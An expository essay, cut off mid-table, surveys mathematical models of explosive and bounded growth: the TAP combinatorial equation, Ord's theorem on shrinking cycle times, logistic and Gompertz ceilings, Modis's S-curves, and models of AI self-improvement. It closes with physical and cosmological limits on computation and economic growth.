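An economy's early growth may reveal little about whether that growth has a ceiling. An economy with ten units of capital and m = 0.99 has a stable state to approach, while one with m = 1 has none, yet the two would grow at almost the same rate for many periods.

### New things from old ones

None of these models describes what an invention is made of. Stuart Kauffman's Theory of the Adjacent Possible starts from the idea that what can appear next depends on what exists already. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2024), in *The TAP equation*, studied an equation that counts new things as combinations of old ones. In its simplest form it is:

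next M = (1 − μ)M + α(2^M − M − 1)

A set of M items has 2^M − M − 1 combinations of two or more items, which is all 2^M subsets except the empty one and the M single items. At each step, a share α of these combinations succeeds and a share μ of the existing items disappears.

If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two items make one pair, for a total of three items. Those three make three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. The next totals are 127 and about 10^38. This method counts the same combinations again at each step, but counting each one only once barely slows the growth. The totals are then 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17.

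The equation blows up because each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations. Each wait for a new item is therefore at most half the previous one, so the total wait is never more than twice the first, however many items arrive. Starting from two items with α = 0.01, the first new item takes about 100 steps at the initial rate, so the blow-up should come within about 200 steps. In a simulation it came after 85 steps, and the number of items barely grew for most of that time.

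One objection is that most combinations are useless. Jones writes in later work that the economist George Akerlof reportedly answered one such calculation with "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" Cortês and colleagues allow for this by making combinations less likely to succeed the more items they contain, which delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it. The blow-up takes 144 steps when each extra item makes success 100 times less likely and 1,392 steps when it makes success 1,000 times less likely, so the delay grows roughly in proportion to that factor.

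A more serious difficulty is that the equation has no term for the inventors who must try all those combinations. After a few steps, the combinations outnumber the particles in the observable universe. If people could try only a million combinations per step, M could rise by at most a million per step, however many were possible, but it would still have no ceiling. Cortês and colleagues mention a version in which the number of inventors limits growth, but leave it for future work.

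When items can disappear, growth has a threshold like the one under increasing returns. With two items and α = 0.01, gains and losses balance at μ = 0.005. At μ = 0.01, everything eventually disappears. At μ = 0.004999, just below the balance point, M still blows up after 686 steps. The value of μ therefore determines whether M blows up or falls to zero, and only an implausibly precise value could hold M near the level in between.

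In another version, a single item can also lead to a new one, as when someone fixes a fault in an existing design. If this adds 1% per step and one combination in a million succeeds, M grows exponentially for about 210 steps, with no sign of the coming change, until it reaches about 17 and then explodes.

How explosively the equation grows depends on which things can be combined again. *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives several growth laws from it. If only pairs can combine, the number of combinations is M(M − 1)/2, which for large M gives the singular equation with p = 2. The paper applies this to world population on the grounds that reproduction takes two people. That is hard to accept, because doubling a population roughly doubles the number of couples rather than quadrupling it. Kremer's account, based on ideas, explains the same equation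 better.

Their treatment of American patents is more convincing. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses, and the number of patents has grown exponentially with the number of codes. Because codes were added at a fairly steady rate until about 1980, patents grew exponentially over time, with no singularity. In this model a new patent combines codes but doesn't become a code that later patents can combine.

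### When a curve reaches infinity

Ord gives a general test for whether an equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) has a singularity. Climbing by a small amount dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A passes every finite value by that time. The test also requires f(A) to be positive at every level from A₀ upwards. If f falls to zero at some level, growth stops there, and that level is a ceiling.

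For f(A) = 0.1A², starting from A = 1, the integral is 10, which matches the singularity in year ten in the earlier table. For f(A) = 0.1A, each tenfold increase takes about 23 years. Reaching infinity would require infinitely many tenfold increases, so the total time is infinite.

Between these two lies a case that the usual equation, with its single exponent, leaves out:

dA/dt = kA ln A

The percentage growth rate is k ln A, which exceeds any fixed rate once A is large enough. The growth is therefore super-exponential, but the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity. With k = 0.1, A is squared about every seven years, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion in year 35. This is doubly exponential growth, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. An exponential curve with the same starting point and a 10% growth rate would reach only about 66 by year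 35.

Ord suggests how such an equation could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each one's productivity is proportional to ln A because they benefit slightly from one another's discoveries. Total progress is then proportional to A ln A. Ray Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the technological singularity, had already preferred this equation because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

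The zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in these equations. Multiplying A ln A by ln(ln A) gives triply exponential growth, still without a singularity, and the series continues indefinitely. But A(ln A)² leads to a singularity, and so does A^1.001. A process could easily leave this zone if ideas get even slightly harder to find or researchers get in each other's way. Ord thinks the zone would be little more than a curiosity if feedback really were continuous.

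### The time each cycle takes

Real feedback in technology goes in steps. Someone has to design the next system, build it and put it to work before it can help with the one after. Ord therefore replaces the differential equation with a rule for successive cycles:

next A = A + f(A)

If each cycle adds f(A) = A² to A, a starting value of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous version reaches infinity in finite time, but the stepwise version can't if every cycle takes equally long, because only finitely many cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. This is true however fast f grows.

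A singularity is possible only if the cycles get shorter. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth cycle. Ord's theorem states that A has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. A passes every finite value as the number of cycles increases.

If the cycles take a finite total time and A has no upper bound, infinitely many cycles finish by a certain date and A passes every level before then. Both conditions are necessary. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, and if A has an upper bound, no number of cycles will take it past that bound.

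A reaches infinity in finite time only if the cycle times have a finite sum and A grows without limit. Suppose the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. The times add up to only 14.4 after a million cycles, but their sum eventually passes every value, so there is no singularity, however fast A grows per cycle. Now suppose the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, so each cycle adds less than the one before. The times add up to about 100.6, while the total added to A has no limit, so A reaches infinity at that time.

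Solomonoff's example satisfies both conditions. His doublings of computer speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so the total time after n doublings is 4 − 4/2ⁿ years, which approaches four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require speed to double each generation. It still occurs if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, but not if the nth generation is only n times as fast.

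The later cycles in Solomonoff's example are hard to believe. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start and the next doubling takes 17 hours. After twenty, the next doubling takes a minute, which would have to be enough time to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers.

Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings proceed as before and take just under four years, by which time computers are 32 times as fast. From then on, their speed doubles every month, or grows 4,096-fold a year, forever. This minimum doubling time turns the singularity into exponential growth but sets no ceiling, since speed still eventually passes any given value.

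A floor on generation time doesn't always make growth exponential. If each cycle adds a fixed amount, growth is linear. If each adds A², growth stays super-exponential, and A's doubling time shrinks towards zero while its generation time stays the same. The floor limits how many cycles happen in a given time, so it limits the growth rate only if the amount each cycle adds is also limited.

Ord considers such a floor very likely. He estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and developing a better training process for a model takes months. An AI system can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects improvements from that alone to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. On his account, an explosion might begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the cycles, and then continue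 exponentially at machine speed. Growth would level off after that only if there were a separate limit on A itself.

Few people whose models produce a singularity forecast one, because the infinity usually comes from a simplification they know is false, such as assuming that populations adjust instantly, that chips appear as soon as someone designs them, or that feedback has no delay. Antinolfi and colleagues divided time into discrete periods partly to keep output from becoming infinite in finite time. In 1960, three engineers fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, and Kremer presumed they were joking.

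Bellina and colleagues point out that the equations contain no resource that could run out, so the date of the singularity can't indicate when a real limit will take effect. They reject both the view of some writers that the date is a sign growth must soon slow down and the view of others that it marks the approach of a great transition. They also treat singularities as a feature of continuous equations that stepwise models lack. That is true when the steps have a fixed length, as theirs do, but Ord's theorem shows that a stepwise model can still reach a singularity if its steps shorten fast enough. Whether a real process could come close to one depends on how short its slowest necessary step can get.

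## Growth models with a ceiling

To give a growth equation a ceiling, a modeller can add a factor that falls to zero at some level. The best-known result is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst proposed for populations in 1838:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The term kA is ordinary exponential growth, and the bracket is the share of the ceiling K that remains unfilled. If K is 100, A grows at 99% of its exponential rate when A is 1, 50% when A is 50, and 1% when A is 99. With k = 0.1 a year, A takes 46 years to grow from 1 to 50 and another 46 to reach 99. The graph of A over time is a stretched S.

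### Why logistic growth ends at K

Logistic growth stops only at zero, where there is nothing to grow, and at K, where the bracketed term is zero. Zero is unstable because any small positive quantity grows. A positive quantity rises when it is below K and falls when it is above, so it approaches K from either side. Close to K, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of about k, so with k = 0.1 per year it halves about every seven years.

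K is therefore the only stable equilibrium and the lowest ceiling for any path that starts below it. The ceiling and the attractor coincide because the bracketed term reaches zero at K and changes sign there, so choosing this equation means assuming both a ceiling and an attractor.

Verhulst's original logistic model had no preset ceiling K. Tyre points out in *Rethinking the logistic model* that Verhulst wrote the percentage growth rate as r − cA, where A is the population size, r is the growth rate without crowding, and c is how much each extra individual reduces it. Growth stops when A equals r/c. If r is 0.1 and c is 0.001, growth stops at 100. If better food doubles r and c stays the same, it stops at 200. The limit results from births, deaths and crowding, and nothing in the population has to detect how far away it is.

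*Analysis of Logistic Growth Models* (Tsoularis, 2001) gives another derivation, by Alfred Lotka. Lotka assumed that growth depends only on the size of the population and that an empty population doesn't grow. He expanded this unknown growth law as a power series around zero and kept the first two terms, which give the logistic equation. This explains why the curve fits the early slowing of so many processes, but it is much weaker support for using the curve near the ceiling, where A is large and the discarded terms may matter most.

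### Where growth stops accelerating

Other equations have the same kind of ceiling, but A approaches it differently. The Gompertz curve replaces the bracket with a logarithm, ln(K/A), so its percentage growth rate drops by the same amount each time A doubles. A third equation adds a ceiling to the explosive case with p = 2.

| Curve | dA/dt | Level at which the yearly gain peaks | Growth still to come |
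| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gompertz | kA ln(K/A) | 0.37K | 2.7-fold |
| Logistic | kA(1 − A/K) | 0.50K | 2-fold |
| Capped explosive growth | kA²(1 − A/K) | 0.67K | 1.5-fold |

For the Gompertz curve, the gain peaks where ln(K/A) = 1, at A = K/e, or about 0.37K. The other two cases follow from a formula that Tsoularis takes from Blumberg. When dA/dt is proportional to A^p(1 − A/K)^q, the gain peaks at A = pK/(p + q). So when yearly gains stop rising, the ceiling could be from one and a half to nearly three times the present level, depending on which of the three curves is right.

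For most of its history, growth under the capped explosive equation looks as if it had no ceiling. The percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches K/2. With k = 0.1, K = 100 and a starting value of 1, the singularity would come in year 10 if there were no ceiling. With the ceiling, A reaches 10 in year 9.2, 28 in year 10 and 99 in year 10.8. The singularity is replaced by a finite jump, most of which takes about a year and a half.

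### The case for S-curves in technology

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for two decades that technological change as a whole follows a logistic curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that the rate of natural growth is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth that remains, and that every exponential trend eventually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. One of his examples is cumulative US oil production. An exponential curve fits the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does, but the two diverge after that.

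Modis's best example is his forecast of AIDS deaths in the United States. He fitted a curve to data up to 1988, when many people expected the deaths to keep growing exponentially, and it levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths. The actual share levelled off close to that by 1995, and better drugs later reduced it.

Technology as a whole has no such obvious quantity to count. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, constructs one from 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023. He treats the milestones as equally important and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the added complexity is inversely proportional to that time. He then fits the slope of a logistic curve to these complexity values, ordered by milestone number. The fitted slope peaks between the Internet and AI, and the fit puts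 the next milestone of similar importance at about 2050 to 2052.

The fit is close, but it has only 13 data points, because nobody can calculate AI's value until the next milestone arrives. Modis notes that everything before the Renaissance follows a plain exponential, so the evidence for a bend comes from the last five points. Earlier fits allow a rough check. A logistic fit published in 2012 predicted the next milestone for 2033, and an exponential fit to the same data predicted 2009. Modis dates AI's arrival between the two. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) placed the year 1990 at 50.1% of the ceiling, but the newer fit puts the halfway point later.

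The main criticism of Modis is that he fits K without explaining it. In ecology K has a physical meaning. The University of Bologna's *Logistic Model* describes it as the available resources, expressed as the number of organisms they can support. Culpepper's blog post *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* (2015) objects that Modis has not said what the corresponding resource is for technology.

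The objection is a good one, because fitting a logistic curve to rising data generally yields some value of K, whether or not anything is running out. For example, when Modis fitted a logistic curve to world population since 1950, it reached 9.0 billion in 2040 and was already slowing. When he fitted one to population since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion. He gave that number an uncertainty of up to 75% either way, which is far too little to reconcile the two results.

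Culpepper then concludes that technology has no such limit, since imagination has none. That doesn't follow, because an unexplained ceiling may still exist, and people need materials and energy to build what they imagine.

### Feedback against growing difficulty

Two recent models of AI research do include a cause of slowing, because improvements get harder to find, but both still need an assumption about where the ceiling is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures AI capability, x, by the cost of doing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra unit of x divides the cost by the same factor.

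What a small improvement leads to depends on three quantities. The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and so reaches the next system. The hardness, σ, is how quickly further progress gets more difficult as x rises. Burtsev combines them in a reproduction number:

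R = χa/σ

Suppose an improvement makes research 6% more productive, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 2% harder. R is then 3% divided by 2%, or 3/2, so the effect of the improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. The effect fades if R is below 1, which was also the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

In this model, spending more on research speeds up AI progress without changing R, so progress can be fast even when R is below 1. R can also exceed 1 for a group of laboratories when it is below 1 for each of them. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from each other's, their joint R is 1.2. The length of the development cycle limits how fast the feedback can act. If R is 2 and improvements take half a year to feed back into research, a small lead can double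 at most every half year, however much research the laboratories do in the meantime.

Burtsev then adds a finite frontier, X, by making the ease of progress proportional to (1 − x/X)^β. In his main scenarios X is 1 and β is 2, so progress is a quarter as easy halfway to the frontier as at the start, and a twenty-fifth as easy at x = 0.8. The hardness, β/(X − x), rises without limit as x approaches X, so R falls towards zero for any finite recursive gain.

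The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain. The table shows when capability reaches 0.5, which Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 0.8, which he labels artificial superintelligence (ASI). The peak values of R follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Gain a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
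| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With the ceiling fixed at 1, strong feedback shortens the interval between the two thresholds from 72 years to less than six months, so the ceiling alone does not determine how long the transition takes. Even in the fastest scenario R falls below 1, but only at x = 0.87, after capability has passed both thresholds.

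Burtsev chose the parameters to display different kinds of behaviour, so the years in the table are not forecasts. He says that no direct measurements yet constrain the gain, the hardness exponent or the closure curve. He took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and set the two thresholds by hand. The years depend heavily on these choices. For example, without feedback, moving the upper threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would lengthen the interval from 72 years to 192.

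### Estimating how far software can improve

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden try to estimate such a ceiling. Their model starts when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing hardware then stays fixed, so all further progress comes from AI improving AI software.

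Three parameters do most of the work:

- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research, r,** range from 0.4 to 3.6 for software, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the ceiling** is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in training efficiency. AI companies' effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

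Without a ceiling, any r above 1 would lead to a singularity. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering r by an equal amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings. With a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration would end after less than two orders of magnitude, when training efficiency was still about a billionth of its final level. Progress would continue long after that, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

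Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the ceiling in two parts: the gap between AI and human learning efficiency, and the room for improvement beyond it. For the first, they suppose that training the first such AI takes about 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs roughly 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That leaves a gap of about four orders of magnitude, or two to six with uncertainty. For the second, they multiply guesses about separate improvements. More data than one lifetime provides might give a factor of 10 to 100,000, better-quality data 3 to 300, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3 to 30. The full list gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the top of that range to 10, because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might be counted twice.

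Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of recent AI progress (roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT) would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

In the public discussion of the study, a critic objected that these inputs are too crude to constrain a forecast. The study estimates a 3- to 30-fold gain from a better learning algorithm, for instance, but the critic saw no argument that ruled out a gain of 300 times, or three million. The critic also worried that readers would mistake a formal model for evidence. Davidson agreed that this estimate was especially ungrounded and that a wider range would be reasonable, but maintained that the evidence on returns and on the gap to human learning was still informative.

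In reply to another reader, Davidson tested how much the results depend on the ceiling. Raising the upper estimate of the room beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude barely changed the chance of three years' progress in one, but it raised the chance of ten years' progress in one by about ten percentage points. The objection therefore mainly weakens the estimates for the largest explosions. The study also acknowledges that the steady decline in r is a guess. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

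### Ceilings that move

All the models so far have a fixed ceiling, but inventions can raise it. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, extended the logistic model so that the limit itself rises along an S-curve as technologies spread. A population in this model can level off, apparently for good, and then grow again. In their reanalysis, two pulses of growth with one change of limit appeared to fit the population histories of both England and Japan. Growth in the model still has a final ceiling, because the limit eventually stops rising.

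If the limit never stops rising, there is no final ceiling. Suppose a population follows the logistic equation with a maximum growth rate k of 10% a year, while its limit K grows by 2% a year. The population can grow at 2% only if one fifth of K is unfilled, so it settles at 80% of K, whether it starts with far fewer people or far more. That ratio is an attractor, but the population keeps growing below K and has no final state, even if K is known at every moment.

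### Chains of S-curves

Technologies often replace one another before they reach their limits, which produces a chain of S-curves. Ray Kurzweil argued on the website Edge that such a chain adds up to continuing exponential growth. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, for example, transistors replaced them. In his view, the pressure to find a new approach increases as the limits of the old one become clear.

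Modis replies that the chain has a ceiling too, because a larger S-curve encloses the smaller ones. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. But the number of stable elements is finite, and so is the land in Italy where track can be laid. These limits have nothing to do with S-curves, so the examples give little reason to expect a ceiling for technology in general.

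A finite chain of S-curves is always bounded, but an endless chain is bounded only if its additions have a finite sum. If the curves add 100, 50, 25 and so on, halving each time, the total never exceeds 200. If the nth curve adds 100/n, the total has no limit, as in the earlier example with additions of 1/n, but it grows very slowly. Passing 1,000 takes 12,367 curves, or about 250,000 years at one every twenty years. If every curve instead multiplies the level by ten and takes the same amount of time, the chain grows exponentially on average, as Kurzweil expects.

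In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found that wages and inventions grow faster than a city's population, roughly in proportion to N^1.15, where N is the number of people. In their model, a city uses what it produces to maintain itself and to grow. If output rose more slowly than population, growth would stop at a ceiling. Because output rises faster, the model heads for a singularity, where population becomes infinite in a finite time. Real resources are limited, so the city would stall and shrink before then. A major innovation can start a new cycle of growth, but innovations must come faster as the city gets larger.

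A simplified version of their equation leaves out maintenance. In it, if each innovation allows tenfold growth and the N^1.15 scaling continues to hold, each cycle takes 71% as long as the last. Infinitely many cycles would then have to fit into about three and a half times the length of the first. If major innovations cannot arrive that quickly, growth breaks down even though the chain as a whole has no ceiling.

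This complicates Modis's rule of thumb that shortening product lifetimes indicate saturation. In his scheme, the smaller S-curves become shorter as the enclosing curve nears its ceiling. Windows Vista lasted 57% as long as Windows XP, and from this and the expected lifetime of Windows 7 he judged Windows technology to be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012. In Bettencourt and West's model, however, shortening cycles keep growth going. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring how much each cycle adds as well as how long it lasts.

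Burtsev's frontier can move in the same way. A new architecture or theory may push X outwards gradually or in a single jump, and a jump raises R immediately. In his scenario with a gain of 3, if capability has reached 0.9 and the frontier is at 1, R is only 0.15 and improvements soon lose their effect. If a breakthrough moves the frontier to 2, the hardness drops from 20 to 1.8 and R rises to 1.65, so the feedback becomes self-amplifying again. Burtsev therefore treats X as the limit of one research paradigm and makes no claim about a final ceiling. Capability would have a final ceiling only if all future shifts in the frontier added up to a finite amount.

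## What physics limits, and what it leaves open

Modis fitted his ceiling to data, Burtsev chose his for illustration, and Davidson and Houlden pieced theirs together from rough guesses. Physics offers a way to derive one. If a computer has a limited supply of energy, and each operation uses at least a certain amount, dividing the first figure by the second gives an upper limit on the number of operations it can perform. This ceiling holds for every possible design, so nobody needs to know what future computers will look like. But the derivation requires both a finite energy supply and a minimum energy per operation above zero.

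### Limits for a kilogram of matter

The physicist Rolf Landauer found one such minimum energy requirement in 1961. Erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second.

Resetting a bit to 0 produces heat because the basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The information about whether the bit was 0 or 1 must end up elsewhere, and it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

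Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0. A NOT gate loses none because its output reveals its input. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations, which lose no information, can carry out any computation, so in principle computing need not use up any energy. In practice, computers make errors, and clearing them means erasing bits, which uses up energy.

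Quantum mechanics sets a second limit, on speed. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. The energy of a kilogram of matter is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the limit, because each one slows down in proportion.

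No real computer is likely to get near Lloyd's limit. It would have to turn all its mass into energy, and Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power of the Sun. Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations a second for ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit itself, by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial. Lloyd's figure can still be a valid upper bound, though a loose one.

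The third limit is on information. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed a bound on how many bits a region of radius R and energy E can hold:

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

For a kilogram within a radius of one metre, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits. Only a black hole reaches it. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram in a litre could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, tens of billions of times less than the bound for that mass and volume.

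These limits are all per watt, per kilogram or per metre, so a civilisation could get more computation by using more matter. A ceiling on its total computation depends on how much matter it can reach.

### How much matter is within reach

Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that starts from one place can occupy at most a sphere whose radius grows by one light year per year. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so doubling the time gives eight times the volume. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, because after t years it is 3/t per year, which is 3% in year 100, 0.3% in year 1,000 and 0.03% in year 10,000.

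If matter is spread evenly, the amount a civilisation can reach grows no faster than the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. This limits how fast the amount can grow but doesn't by itself cap the total. In an endless universe that didn't expand, a civilisation could go on acquiring matter forever, but the amount it used could not keep growing exponentially.

The expansion of the universe also limits how far growth can spread. In the standard cosmological model, an unexplained "dark energy" of constant density makes the expansion accelerate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how far the effects of our present actions could reach. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years, so light will take longer and longer to cross the gaps between them. A signal sent today will never get past the galaxies that are now 16.5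 billion light years away.

About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, under 5% of those we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach. Ord calculates that the expansion of the universe carries about three more galaxies out of reach every year. In about 150 billion years, only the galaxies bound to ours by gravity will still be within reach. That group has 55 galaxies today, including our own.

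Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, turn this into a limit on all future computation. They imagine machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it home. Radiation sent from more than halfway to the horizon can never arrive, so only an eighth of the volume is usable. Expansion also stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average. Only 1/64 of the energy in the matter within the horizon therefore reaches home, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

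The calculation also needs a minimum energy per bit. A universe with this kind of horizon never cools to absolute zero, because the horizon gives off very faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. Keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy. At that temperature the minimum, kT ln 2, is about 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, and dividing the available energy by it gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. If the machines instead compute where they are and send back only their results, the total is about a sixth as large.

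Exponential growth would reach even this number quickly. Going from one bit to 1.35 × 10^120 takes about 400 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, the fast version of Moore's law for computer chips, this takes 600 years, which Krauss and Starkman think is the longest the law could last for any civilisation.

The weak point is the assumed minimum energy per operation, because reversible operations need not use that much. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, had already considered computers that use almost no energy. They argued that a finite supply of information allows only finitely many distinct computations, so a computer that ran forever would have to repeat itself.

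### Endless thought on a finite budget

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could go on thinking forever with a finite amount of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, and that a copy adapted to a lower temperature would have the same thoughts more slowly. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast and use half as much energy per thought, so its power consumption would fall to a quarter. Each thought would therefore take less and less energy as the universe cooled.

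The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. The maximum rate at which a given amount of matter can radiate heat is proportional to the cube of its temperature, so a mind at half the temperature produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking only part of the time but radiating heat all the time.

In his worked example, temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as t^(-3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking is proportional to their product, so it falls as t^(-3/4). Power is proportional to the square of the temperature times the share of time awake, so it falls as t^(-9/8). Over all future time, total thinking is therefore unlimited, while total energy use is finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off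 in eight hours. But total thinking grows only as t^(1/4), so each doubling requires the universe to become 16 times as old.

Dyson's example shows that a limit on energy doesn't by itself limit computation. For computation to be limited, the minimum energy per operation must also stay above some fixed value, and in Dyson's universe it falls towards zero.

Whether it does so in ours depends on cosmology. Dyson assumed a universe that expands forever without accelerating, but in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) explains that a universe with constant dark energy can't cool to nearly absolute zero, so living things would eventually be unable to shed their waste heat. In their reply to Dyson, Krauss and Starkman argue that the energy and information a civilisation can ever recover are finite whatever the history of the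 expansion, unless exotic effects of strong gravity remove the limit.

In 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence was 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations strong, depending on which supernova data the team included, short of the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. If dark energy faded and the acceleration stopped, the horizon and its minimum temperature could disappear too, and Ord warns that his limits might not hold in that case. But the data cover only the past, and several futures fit them, including an eventual collapse, in which Dyson's own calculations rule out endless thought.

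### Could the economy outgrow the atoms?

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, applies similar reasoning to the economy. If it grows by 2% a year, after 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, even with a high estimate of its mass and the assumption that all of it is hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could get far beyond the galaxy in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

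The conclusion would hold even if people could somehow use all 20 billion galaxies in Ord's count at once, because 2% growth would use up the extra room in about 1,200 years. Karnofsky calculates that an economy would reach the limit within about 250 years if it doubled every year, and within 20 if it doubled every month.

The obvious objection is that economic value isn't a physical quantity. People pay more for a good novel than for a bad one of the same length. One reader in the online discussion of *This Can't Go On* found the connection between GDP and atoms obscure. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* addresses a stronger version of the objection, that ever-increasing creativity could keep improving life without using more material.

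One reply is that even the most immaterial product has to be stored or run on something. Suppose engineers could fit a complete computer, with every game and film ever made, into a single atom. For 2% growth to last 8,200 years, every atom in the galaxy would still have to be worth more than everything the world now produces.

Another reply is that physics limits value as well as production. A commenter on *This Can't Go On* mentioned a paper, written with Anders Sandberg, that makes this argument. Things have value to someone, and any mind that values them is a physical system that can hold only a finite amount of information, so it can distinguish only finitely many outcomes. One of those must be the best.

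This second reply gives a good reason to think that value has a maximum, but it doesn't establish how high the maximum is. A mind that can distinguish only ten outcomes might still value the best one a trillion times as much as the worst. The figure of 8,200 years therefore depends on a judgement about how much value an atom could plausibly carry. Karnofsky accepts this. He can imagine people one day supporting several of today's civilisations per atom, but he wouldn't bet on it.

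### Estimates for AI, loop by loop

The limits on AI progress that people might reach this century are much lower than the cosmic ones. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates them for three feedback loops: AI improving its own software, AI designing better chips, and AI using robots to help build more chips. It measures all three in effective compute, which counts a gain in software efficiency as if it were extra hardware. Each chance in the table is the probability that progress speeds up once AI has fully automated that loop, ignoring the other loops and human obstacles such as regulation.

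| Loop | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) | Chance that progress speeds up | Main delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 12 | 50% | Months to train a new model |
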